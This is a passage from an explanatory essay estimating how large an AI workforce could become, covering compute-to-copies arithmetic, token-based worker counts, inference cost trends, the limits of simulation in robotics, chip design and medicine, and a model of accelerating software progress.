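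To make the copies faster, the operator could spread the model over each group of ten chips and run only ten copies per group. Each copy would then produce about 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand chips would run only 1,000 copies. Total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, so each token would cost about 15 times as much. This example assumes that the ten chips can exchange data without delay. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses a fuller model that includes these delays to calculate the fastest speed available at each cost per token.

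### Turning a training cluster into a workforce

A company that has just trained a model already has a great deal of hardware that could run it. The number of copies is

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{training FLOP}}{\text{training time} \times \text{FLOP per second per copy}}.$$

The training FLOP divided by the training time is the speed of the cluster. Dividing that by the speed one copy needs gives the number of copies the cluster can run.

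A cluster that does $5\times10^{26}$ operations in a 90-day training run averages about $6.4\times10^{19}$ a second. A running model does roughly two operations per token for each active parameter, so Mistral Large 4, with 49 billion active parameters, needs about 98 billion operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, one copy needs $9.8\times10^{12}$ operations a second. The cluster could therefore run about 6.6 million copies if it used its chips as efficiently as it did during training. The number is high because training runs process many trillions of tokens, while a single copy at this speed would produce fewer than 800 million in the same 90 days.

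In practice the chips would run fewer copies. During training they can process long stretches of text at once, which uses more of their computing capacity, but a running copy produces one token at a time, and its speed is limited by how fast the chips can read from memory. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses only 5% to 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. If training uses 40%, as Dean assumes, the estimate falls from 6.6 million copies to between 0.8 and 4.9 million. A company with a cluster this large would probably also train a larger model, and ten times as many active parameters would mean a tenth as many copies.

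Dean expects the leading AI company of 2027 to use only about 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, because running more would leave too little compute for their experiments. Even so, Dean forecasts that the company will run 300,000 copies early in the year and 600,000 by the end, at 230 to 430 tokens a second each.

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives an earlier and much larger estimate, using an approach from a report by Ajeya Cotra. It assumes that a human-level system will arrive around 2036, take $10^{30}$ operations to train, and need $10^{14}$ operations a second to run. The compute used for training would then be enough to run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. So the developer could run some 300 million copies for a year each, more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Google. Each copy needs about ten times as much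 compute to run as in the example with 49 billion active parameters, but the training run is 2,000 times as large.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also expects the resources used for training to be enough to run millions of instances. He says clusters should be large enough for this by about 2027, and the model could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed unless the physical world or slow software slows it down.

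### From tokens to workers

Estimates of an AI workforce count digital workers rather than running copies, because one copy may do more or less work than one person. A digital worker is the amount of running AI needed to do as much as one person working full time, on tasks the AI can do. At 100 tokens a second, a copy writes about twelve times as fast as a person thinks, and it can run 24 hours a day, but it may need far more words than a person to do the same job.

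In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy. It used press reports to estimate that OpenAI ran its models on hardware equivalent to 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about $10^{25}$ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so this hardware could process roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

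Epoch's researchers also estimated the daily number of tokens from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens. They added 25% for customers who connect their own software to the model, which brought the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The harder step is deciding how many tokens make a day's work. People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would be the work of about 80 million people. But one of GPT-5's tokens might not achieve as much as a token's worth of human thought, so Epoch also used software tasks from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that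 took a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two conversions, Epoch estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Some earlier estimates divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. If the brain does $10^{15}$ operations a second, OpenAI's hardware could match only about 100,000 brains, about one-seventieth of 7 million. The brain may be the wrong basis for comparison, because nobody knows precisely how much computation it does, and software may need much more or much less for the same task.

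Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, adapted the token method to AI researchers. They assumed that OpenAI could generate $10^{13}$ tokens a day and that a researcher's working day corresponds to $5\times10^{5}$ tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The $5\times10^{5}$ figure is the average number of tokens that models used on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours. It doesn't by itself show that the models did a researcher's day of work.

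| Estimate | Equivalent of one person's working day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, speed of thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI, computation in the brain | $10^{15}$ operations a second | about 100,000 |
| Chan and colleagues, research tasks | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |

The figures of 20 million and 7 million are fairly close, but this is only weak confirmation because Chan and colleagues took their method from Epoch and looked at the same company. They also assume that systems as good as human experts will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

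Both estimates count only tasks that AI can do. If AI can do half of a job, 7 million digital workers could do that half for a great many people, but people would still have to do the rest. If AI learned to do AI research, however, a developer could assign all 7 million to it. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together employ only around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers.

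The amount of hardware has grown since these OpenAI estimates, and how much more it can grow depends on the supply of chips. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. However, an agent isn't necessarily equivalent to a full-time worker.

Another problem with counting tokens is that some cost much more than others. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the token use of programming agents at the list prices of a model called Kimi K3. With the model set to think briefly, about 90% of the tokens were cached input, which is text the model had already processed and for which the server had kept the results. The agent's output made up less than 4% of the tokens but more than half of the cost. A company can therefore report an enormous number of tokens a day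 when most of them are text its models had already processed.

### Is the work getting cheaper?

An employer might pay a software engineer $50 to $100 to spend an hour debugging some code. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. People disagree about whether such prices are falling, partly because they measure different things.

According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question, so the total cost doesn't always fall with the price per token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Between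 April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score in science or mathematics fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The average for software engineering was similar, but it was based on so little data that the cost might not have fallen at all.

Part of the decline comes from cheaper chips and from competition, which cuts sellers' profits. To isolate the effect of better software, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose weights anyone can download and run, because competition keeps their prices close to cost. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they were left with a decline by a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

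Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The price of matching last year's best performance can fall while the price of beating it rises. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but beating the record takes a hundred times as much of it, beating the record costs ten times as much. On the science questions, about half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending on each run.

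Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall. Zhu combined the list prices of hundreds of models with an ability score for each, estimated from many benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Companies hardly ever cut the prices of existing models. The price of ability fell when a better model came out at a similar price, and two months with important releases, February and September 2025, account for half of the total fall. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall at all. When Zhu left out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated fall slowed to around 30% a year.

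These are prices per token. Zhu's data don't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, mainly because the number of tokens each model needs per task was available only for the summer of 2026, and the calculation uses that number for every earlier month. So the study doesn't show that AI work has stopped getting cheaper.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, or by 92%, much more than 40%. That estimate, by Emberson and Roodman, tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance with any model and any amount of thinking. The gap is partly because Zhu averages over the whole market. But even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest models above a certain ability, the price per token fell by just 37% to 57% a year. Emberson and Roodman also count savings from needing fewer tokens, and their data begin in 2023, when prices may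 have been falling faster. Their measure is closer to what matters for an AI workforce, since an employer pays for finished work, but it describes a customer who always finds the best deal. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that make up their cheapest options, so they can't settle the matter.

### Why the first expert-level systems might be expensive

A developer can get better answers from an AI by training it more or by letting it think longer each time, which is called inference scaling. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares more training to sending an employee to university and more inference to giving the employee longer to write each report. The employer pays for university once, but for the extra hours with every report.

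Ord calculates that if a developer uses inference scaling to get the benefit of a tenfold increase in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text), every use of the model costs ten times as much. If human-level work would otherwise have taken 10,000 times as much pre-training, a system that might have cost $1 an hour could instead cost $10,000. Companies would barely use it at first, and it would spread through the economy as its price fell, perhaps years after training ended.

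An early example is the preview version of OpenAI's o3 model, which attempted a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI in December 2024. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 a puzzle on the model's most expensive setting. Ord thinks a person would solve one for less than $5. He says his ten-year-old can do it in a couple of minutes, while the model wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

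Longer thinking isn't always necessary. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents given only the original report of one bug fixed it 47% of the time with little thinking and 99% of the time with a lot. A clearer description of the bug worked as well as the extra thinking. On most of the other tasks, agents nearly always succeeded with little thinking.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the more basic objection that inference bills have risen mainly because models now do longer tasks, which ought to cost more. Models' cost relative to a person's hasn't increased. On tasks just long enough for a leading model to fail half the time, the model costs about 3% as much as a person. Trying every task twice would bring the cost to only 6%, plus the cost of checking which attempts worked.

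Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts part of Ord's argument. It agrees that when a model can already solve a problem by thinking for longer, letting it do so is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that harder tasks may require more steps. But it points out that there is very little data on how the cost of reinforcement learning grows, and that this training has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

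A high price would mean a small workforce. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* gives a rough calculation for the first systems that can match top human experts, supposing that they cost ten times as much as the experts do. The developer has $15 million worth of compute an hour, an expert costs $300 an hour, and the AI works about four times as many hours as a person because it never stops. The number of experts it could replace is

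$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{300 \times 10} \times 4 = 20{,}000.$$

This is a thousandth of Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million, and most of the difference comes from the assumed running cost. If a copy costs 3% as much to run as a human, which is Redwood's figure, rather than ten times as much, the same formula gives about 6.7 million.

Redwood's figure and the tenfold cost could both be right, since the first describes tasks that leading models can already do about half the time and the second is a guess about a system that doesn't exist yet. A developer trying to match the best human experts for the first time will probably use as much inference as it takes, and only later work out how to do it cheaply. The rising cost of record benchmark scores fits this pattern. For some work, it might still be more useful to run more copies of cheaper, weaker systems in the meantime.

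How long the expensive period would last depends on how quickly the cost falls. The essay with the estimate of 20,000 notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, released roughly a year and a half after GPT-4, was about 100 times cheaper and perhaps about as capable. If AI sped up research so much that efficiency improved 50-fold a year, the same spending would support a million expert-level workers a year later, and the author finds it plausible that the expensive period would last three months or less. Without that acceleration, it could last much longer. Gundlach and colleagues measured costs falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and at that rate it would take about two years to get from 20,000 workers to a million on the same budget. At Zhu's 40% a year, it would take nearly eight.

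## How much can be tested in simulation before anything is built?

However many AI engineers a company can afford to run, their designs for physical things still have to work. According to the computation-first argument, these designs can be tested cheaply in software. A simulated test uses computer time but no materials, and a failure leaves nothing to clear up. Simulation also allows far more tests at once than any workshop could run. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel on GPUs, faster than real time.

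A simulation is a calculation of what would happen. To run one, an engineer needs to know the laws that govern the thing being simulated, the right numbers to put into them, and a way to finish the calculation in a reasonable time. Some physical tests are necessary too, because they may be the only way to discover that the simulation leaves out something important. All of this is easy for a steel ball dropped from a roof but harder for a sheet of paper, although the same laws apply, because the paper's path depends on tiny air currents and on exactly how it leaves the hand.

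Robots are often hard to simulate accurately, and Aljalbout and colleagues list many ways simulators get them wrong. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs and the objects it handles as perfectly rigid, but real ones bend. Friction is hard to measure and changes as parts wear out. A battery's voltage drops when the motors work hard, which makes the motors weaker than the control program was designed for. Simulating in smaller time steps reduces some errors but takes longer.

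A program trained in simulation can also learn to exploit these errors. If simulated rubber grips too well, the program may get an excellent score in the simulator by holding cups in a way that would fail with every real one.

### What happens to the best of a thousand designs

Suppose an AI engineer draws up 1,000 designs for a pump. Their true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a design with a quality of 2 is better than about 98% of the others. The simulator's score for each design is its true quality plus a random error, which also has a variance of 1. The engineer chooses the design with the highest score.

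The scores have a variance of 2, and the highest of 1,000 values from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore

$$3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6.$$

Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of the winning score is error. The winner's expected true quality is about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the simulator were perfect.

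| Simulated trials | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality | With a perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Running more trials finds better pumps, but it is a very inefficient way to make up for a poor model. The engineer would need about 250,000 trials with this simulator to do as well as 1,000 with a perfect one. The gap between the winning pump's score and its actual quality also grows with more trials, because the score rises twice as fast as the quality.

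Physical tests help much more. If the engineer builds the ten highest-scoring pumps out of 1,000, measures each one accurately and keeps the best, that pump's expected quality is about 3.0. Reaching the same quality by simulation alone would take around 50,000 trials.

Random errors of this kind are fairly harmless. Suppose instead that one pump design in a thousand also triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its quality. With 100 trials, the bug probably won't turn up, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.6. With 10,000 trials, about ten designs will trigger it and one of them will almost certainly win, so the expected quality falls to about 1.1.

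### A robot hand that practised for 13,000 years

One way to deal with simulator errors is to train a program in many different simulations, all slightly wrong. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used this method at OpenAI to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the hard part was turning them without dropping the cube.

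A real cube has small plastic tabs inside, some springiness and a lot of friction. The researchers varied these properties at random in the simulation, which is called domain randomisation, rather than trying to measure them all precisely. If a control program works on simulated cubes that are heavier, lighter, stickier and more slippery than the real one, it has a good chance of working on the real one too.

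The researchers also automated the choice of how much to vary each property:

1. Training begins in a single simulated world, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. The computer picks one property, such as the size of the cube, and sets it to the highest or lowest value allowed so far. The other properties vary at random within their own limits.
3. If the control program does well enough on average in these conditions, the computer widens the limit. If the program does badly, the computer narrows it.
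4. The computer repeats this for all the properties while training continues, so the simulated worlds get more varied as the program improves.

By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is about 9.8) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. No fixed routine would work well in all these worlds, so the program had to use its memory to identify which kind it was in. In simulated tests, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and Akkaya and colleagues could usually tell from the contents of its memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

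They compared different kinds of training on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to as many as 50 target positions in a row.

| How the simulated worlds varied | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic limits, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic limits, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

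The first two programs did about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand one did five times as well as the other. The simulated scores barely predicted this difference, though the real averages are rough because each program had only ten real trials. The loss of performance when something moves from simulation to the physical world is called the sim-to-real gap.

Image recognition had the same problem. Akkaya and colleagues trained a model to estimate which way the cube was facing from camera images. Without randomisation, its error was about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, which is close to useless. With randomisation, the error rose to 6.5 degrees on simulated images but fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones.

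For the Rubik's Cube, the hand practised for about 13,000 simulated years over several months. In ten real trials using a cube with sensors inside, the best program got through at least half of a full scramble six times and all of it twice. With cameras alone, it managed half of the scramble twice and never finished. This success rate is modest, but a real hand could not have practised for 13,000 years, and practice on that scale would have worn out many of its tendons.

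### Robots trained in simulation in 2026

Results have improved a good deal since then, at least for some tasks. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes a robot model called MolmoBot that learned to handle objects without any data from real robots. It trained on 1.7 million demonstrations that simple planning programs produced in simulated homes with varying light, friction, surfaces and camera positions. In 120 real trials of picking up objects and placing them elsewhere, MolmoBot succeeded 79.2% of the time. The rival model $\pi_{0.5}$, whose training included more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded 39.2% of the time.

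Part of that difference could come from MolmoBot's newer design. To check, the researchers trained a model with the design of an older rival, $\pi_0$, on the simulated data alone. This version succeeded 46.5% of the time and clearly outperformed the original $\pi_0$, so the simulated data did improve performance.

*Zero-HLM* (2026) compares simulated and real demonstrations for training a humanoid robot to walk to an object and handle it. With 100 simulated demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 43.3% of real attempts, close to the 46.7% it achieved with 100 real ones. With 800 simulated demonstrations, it succeeded in 66.7%. When the researchers changed the robot's starting point, the table's location or the objects, the robot succeeded in 69% of attempts after training on the 800 simulated demonstrations and 23% after training on the 100 real ones. Using 800 real demonstrations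 might have closed the gap, but people would have had to perform them.

Robots can also learn skills in simulation and store them as code. In *Skill2Real* (2026), an AI agent learns small skills in simulation, keeps the ones that work, and combines them into longer plans. On a real robot arm, the agent's average completion rate across four tasks was 27.5% without this skill library and 78.75% with it. The library is a file, so it could be copied the same day to every other arm that can run it.

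Other results are much weaker. The system in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) succeeded in 35% of its real attempts after training on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five models averaged a 25% success rate. It put a banana on a plate in four out of ten attempts but hung a mug on a rack in only one out of ten. These studies used different robots and tasks, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

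Simulation seems to work best for rigid objects that a robot only has to grasp and move. MolmoBot's training left out cloth and other soft objects, and tasks that depend on complicated contact between surfaces, because its simulator can't represent them accurately. A version of MolmoBot trained to open doors succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulation but in only two of nine attempts on real doors, partly because of hardware faults.

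Even lessons about how to train a model can fail to transfer from simulation to the real world. When the Ai2 researchers trained a model to pick up more kinds of object, its score in simulation rose but its real performance soon stopped improving, so a developer who looked only at the simulator would have kept adding objects.

A success rate of 79.2% is also far below what most jobs need. If a job takes ten such steps, failures are independent, and the robot can't retry a failed step, it will finish the job about one time in ten. The researchers expect that robots may need data from the places where they will work to become reliable.

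### Why chips that pass their tests still fail

Chips ought to be one of the best cases for simulation, because engineers choose every part of the design and digital logic follows exact rules. Mistakes in manufactured chips are very expensive, so companies have a strong reason to find them in software first. They check a design with simulation, mathematical proofs and emulation, in which special hardware imitates the future chip so that programs can run on it. This checking, called verification, takes about half of a typical project's time.

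Even so, the first manufactured version of a chip usually isn't ready for production. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported that theirs was, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most projects in 2026 needed several rounds of manufacturing.

Siemens EDA, which runs the study with the survey firm Wilson Research Group, sells verification software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. For the 2024 edition, Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers while Wilson carried out the survey, according to Siemens EDA's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). The 2026 edition had 320 participants who worked on this type of chip. Siemens EDA says that an especially large number of participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated designs.

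The longer trend is less certain. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical first-time success rate at around 30%, followed by 24% in the survey before 2024. But the survey's respondents came from industry lists until 2024, when it switched to a commercial sample provider. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against directly comparing results from before and after the switch. The fall from 14.4% to 5% came after the switch, so the new recruiting method can't explain it.

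Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes a common kind of failure. Each block of the chip works, every formal check passes, and the software starts up in emulation, but the finished product fails because its parts affect each other in a way that appears only in real use. Different teams may have tested those parts separately, each with its own assumptions about the rest, though the study doesn't establish a cause.

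Other mistakes originate in the specification, before simulation begins. Frank Schirrmeister, a Synopsys executive, told Semiconductor Engineering that specification changes were behind most of the design errors that force a chip to be revised and manufactured again. A perfect simulator could confirm that a chip meets its specification even if the specification is wrong.

Still, getting billions of transistors to work together after a handful of attempts would be impossible without simulation. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four extra spins, so a first version that isn't ready for sale may not surprise them. But the survey shows that simulation leaves some physical trial and error even where people know the rules exactly, and each round of manufacturing typically takes months.

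AI may reduce the number of rounds. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants used AI for verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9% described it as broadly integrated into their work. First-silicon success still fell. It might have fallen further without AI, or the tools might not have been in use long enough to matter.

### Proteins are quicker to test than medicines

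Biology has neither the exact rules of a chip nor a complete list of parts, but computers have still become very useful for designing proteins. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned to do this from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over about five decades, rather than by simulating how proteins fold, so its quick predictions depend on slow physical work. They are usually accurate but occasionally badly wrong.

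Other programs design new proteins, for example to attach to a particular part of a virus. A laboratory then makes the proteins and measures the share that attach, called the hit rate. Early methods often needed thousands of designs to find a few that worked, but newer methods often need a hundred or fewer to find one.

The programs can be valuable even if most of their designs fail. If one design in a thousand works, a laboratory that tests a hundred has about a 10% chance of finding any that work. If one in ten works, it will almost certainly find several. The failures matter little because a laboratory can make and test a whole batch of small proteins together. The pump engineer who built the ten best designs took a similar approach, but a protein is much cheaper to build.

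To be a useful medicine, a protein that attaches to its target must also reach the right part of the body, have the intended effect there, and not cause serious harm. Nobody can simulate a whole patient well enough to check this, so the drug has to be tested in people. Roughly nine out of ten candidates that enter human trials never reach the market. Some trials are slow because the disease progresses slowly, so researchers who want to know whether a drug slows memory loss over eighteen months have to wait that long to find out.

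Suppose a medicine takes four years to design and seven years to test. An AI that designs it in a day shortens the total from eleven years to about seven. Better predictions could also raise the share of candidates that succeed. If that share rose from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, but each would still take seven years to test.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological development in less than ten years. It predicts the largest gains in fields where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. It predicts smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

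Mathematics and much of computer science have no sim-to-real gap because the work can be tested directly in software. A program meant to run on a computer, for example, can be tested by running it on one. The same is mostly true of AI research, although a small training run is only a rough guide to a large one.

### Could a far more capable AI do without physical trial and error?

Hutter assumes that a powerful enough computer could simulate every physical process. This assumption doesn't address how long the calculation would take or whether anyone would have the correct starting data. Calculation time, lack of data and chaos would limit even a very intelligent system.

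In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. If forecasters measure today's weather a thousand times more precisely, the forecast stays useful for only ten more days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Another ten days would require another thousandfold improvement, however intelligent the forecaster is.

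More detailed simulations also need much more computation. To simulate the air around a wing, a computer divides the space into small cells. Making the cells ten times smaller in each direction requires a thousand times as many, and the time steps usually have to be ten times shorter too, so the calculation takes about 10,000 times as much work. The work for an exact calculation in quantum physics can grow far faster. For a general system of $n$ particles with two possible states each, the computer has to track $2^n$ numbers. Fifty particles need about $10^{15}$ numbers and a hundred need about $10^{30}$, far more than any computer could store.

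Missing facts are a more basic problem. If the evidence so far fits more than one answer, only a new observation can show how much a particular bearing has worn, or whether an unknown protein in the liver breaks down a new drug.

One argument for needing much less trial and error is that engineers rarely need perfect predictions. A sailor can't predict every gust but can still steer to the harbour. Similarly, OpenAI's robot hand corrected its grip when the cube slipped, even though its program couldn't predict exactly how it would slip. A capable AI could avoid designs that depend on chaotic behaviour, add sensors and corrections where it can't avoid them, and keep a backup plan.

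It could also find calculations that need less computing power. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without following every atom as the protein folds, and a better theory can sometimes replace an enormous simulation with a short formula. But it is hard to know when to trust these shortcuts. A model trained on known proteins may fail on a very unusual one, and checking its prediction may require the experiment that the model was meant to replace.

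Choosing experiments better could save even more. Suppose there are 1,000 possible explanations for why a pump fails. Checking them one at a time could take 999 tests, but if each test rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough. Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so evenly, but a researcher who thinks hard between tests usually needs fewer of them. An AI that has read the whole literature might also find that someone measured the crucial quantity decades ago for a different reason.

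A far more capable AI would probably need many fewer experiments, but it is hard to see how it could need none, because two theories can both fit the results from every pump built so far and still predict different results for the next one.

The time an AI saves depends on how many rounds of testing remain and how long each one takes. Suppose a new engine needs ten rounds, each with six months of design followed by six months of building and testing, for a total of ten years. An AI that designs instantly cuts the total to five years. If it also learns enough from each test to need only three rounds, the engine is ready in eighteen months, and any further saving has to come from faster building and testing.

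## Could better software alone keep AI progress accelerating?

AI researchers can test most new ideas on computers they already have, whereas engineers have to build a new engine before they can test it. If AI systems did the research, better software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers could improve the software again. Better chips also help engineers design the next chips, but it takes years to get from a new design to a working data centre. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately.

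A loop like this doesn't have to speed up, because improvements also get harder to find. Suppose one improvement doubles the number of automated researchers. If the next improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much work, the doubled workforce finishes it in 75% of the time the first one took. If it takes three times as much work, the workforce needs 50% longer, and the loop slows down.

### When the loop speeds up

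Most models of the loop use much the same research equation as Erdil and Besiroglu's model of the economy:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the software and $E$ is the effective amount of research labour, human or artificial. As before, $\lambda$ measures the returns to parallel labour, but $\beta$ replaces $\phi$ as the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

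Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of software quality, $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as the software improves, so keeping it steady requires more and more researchers.

Full automation makes $E$ depend on $A$. If better software halves the compute each automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many, so $E$ rises in proportion to $A$. The link is less clear if better software makes training more efficient instead, because the researchers then become more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume $E$ still rises in proportion to $A$, but they call this assumption potentially questionable.

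Substituting $E = kA$, where $k$ is a constant, gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

The growth rate rises with $A$ if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Researchers usually write this condition as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research effort. If $r$ is 1.4, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.4 doublings of software quality. With full automation, better software supplies more research effort, so each doubling of effort leads to more than one further doubling, and growth speeds up. If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling leads to less than one further doubling, and growth slows down.

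### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use this model to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate. They take $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which are averages of the estimates that Ho and Whitfill give for three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). These values make $r$ about 1.39 and the growth rate proportional to $A^{0.39}$. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of $2^{0.39} \approx 1.31$, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

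For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of training. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third takes 2.6, and the ninth takes only about two weeks. The pace has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up, nine doublings take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

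By then, five weeks bring as much progress as a year does today.

This calculation starts from today's pace of progress, so it leaves out any sudden jump when a company goes from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones. It also leaves out any shortage of chips or data, so it could easily overestimate how fast progress would be.

It also describes only software progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation of the same loop, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from using more compute. If that is right and the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast as now just to keep AI progress at its present pace. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, software would take nine or ten months to reach that speed.

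The value of $\lambda$ is also suspicious. If it were 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6, even though researchers often duplicate each other's work. If $\lambda$ is really 0.7 and $\beta$ is still 1.01, $r$ falls to about 0.7, and each doubling takes 24% longer than the one before.

However, changing $\lambda$ while leaving $\beta$ alone isn't quite right, because data on past growth in research effort and software quality mainly determine the ratio between the two exponents. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, takes this ratio from earlier research, sets a value for $\lambda$, and calculates $\beta$ from the two. If $r$ stays at 1.39 and $\lambda$ is 0.7, then $\beta$ is about 0.5 and progress still accelerates, but less quickly.

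| λ | β | r | Each doubling takes | Nine doublings take | Pace after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long as the last | 17 months | 11 times today's |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% as long | 25 months | 3.4 times today's |
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 124% as long | about 9 years | one-seventh of today's |

So an $r$ above 1 means that progress accelerates, but not necessarily quickly. The default values in *GATE* are $\lambda = 0.4$ and $r = 1.25$. With these values in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the pace of progress would take more than six years to rise tenfold, and by then the software would have to be trillions of times better. The software would probably hit a physical or mathematical limit long before that.

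An $r$ below 1 still allows a large burst of progress. In the case shown in the last row of the table, if automation made research ten times as fast overnight, the pace would then start to fall but take about 17 months to return to today's level (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Software would improve nearly 1,700-fold in that time, compared with less than 14-fold at today's pace.

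### How well does anyone know r?

The evidence on $r$ is limited. The best data are for computer chess, for which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports an estimate of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is below 1, but the error is large enough that the true value could well be above 1. The paper concludes that the returns might be high enough for explosive growth and that developers should prepare for it.

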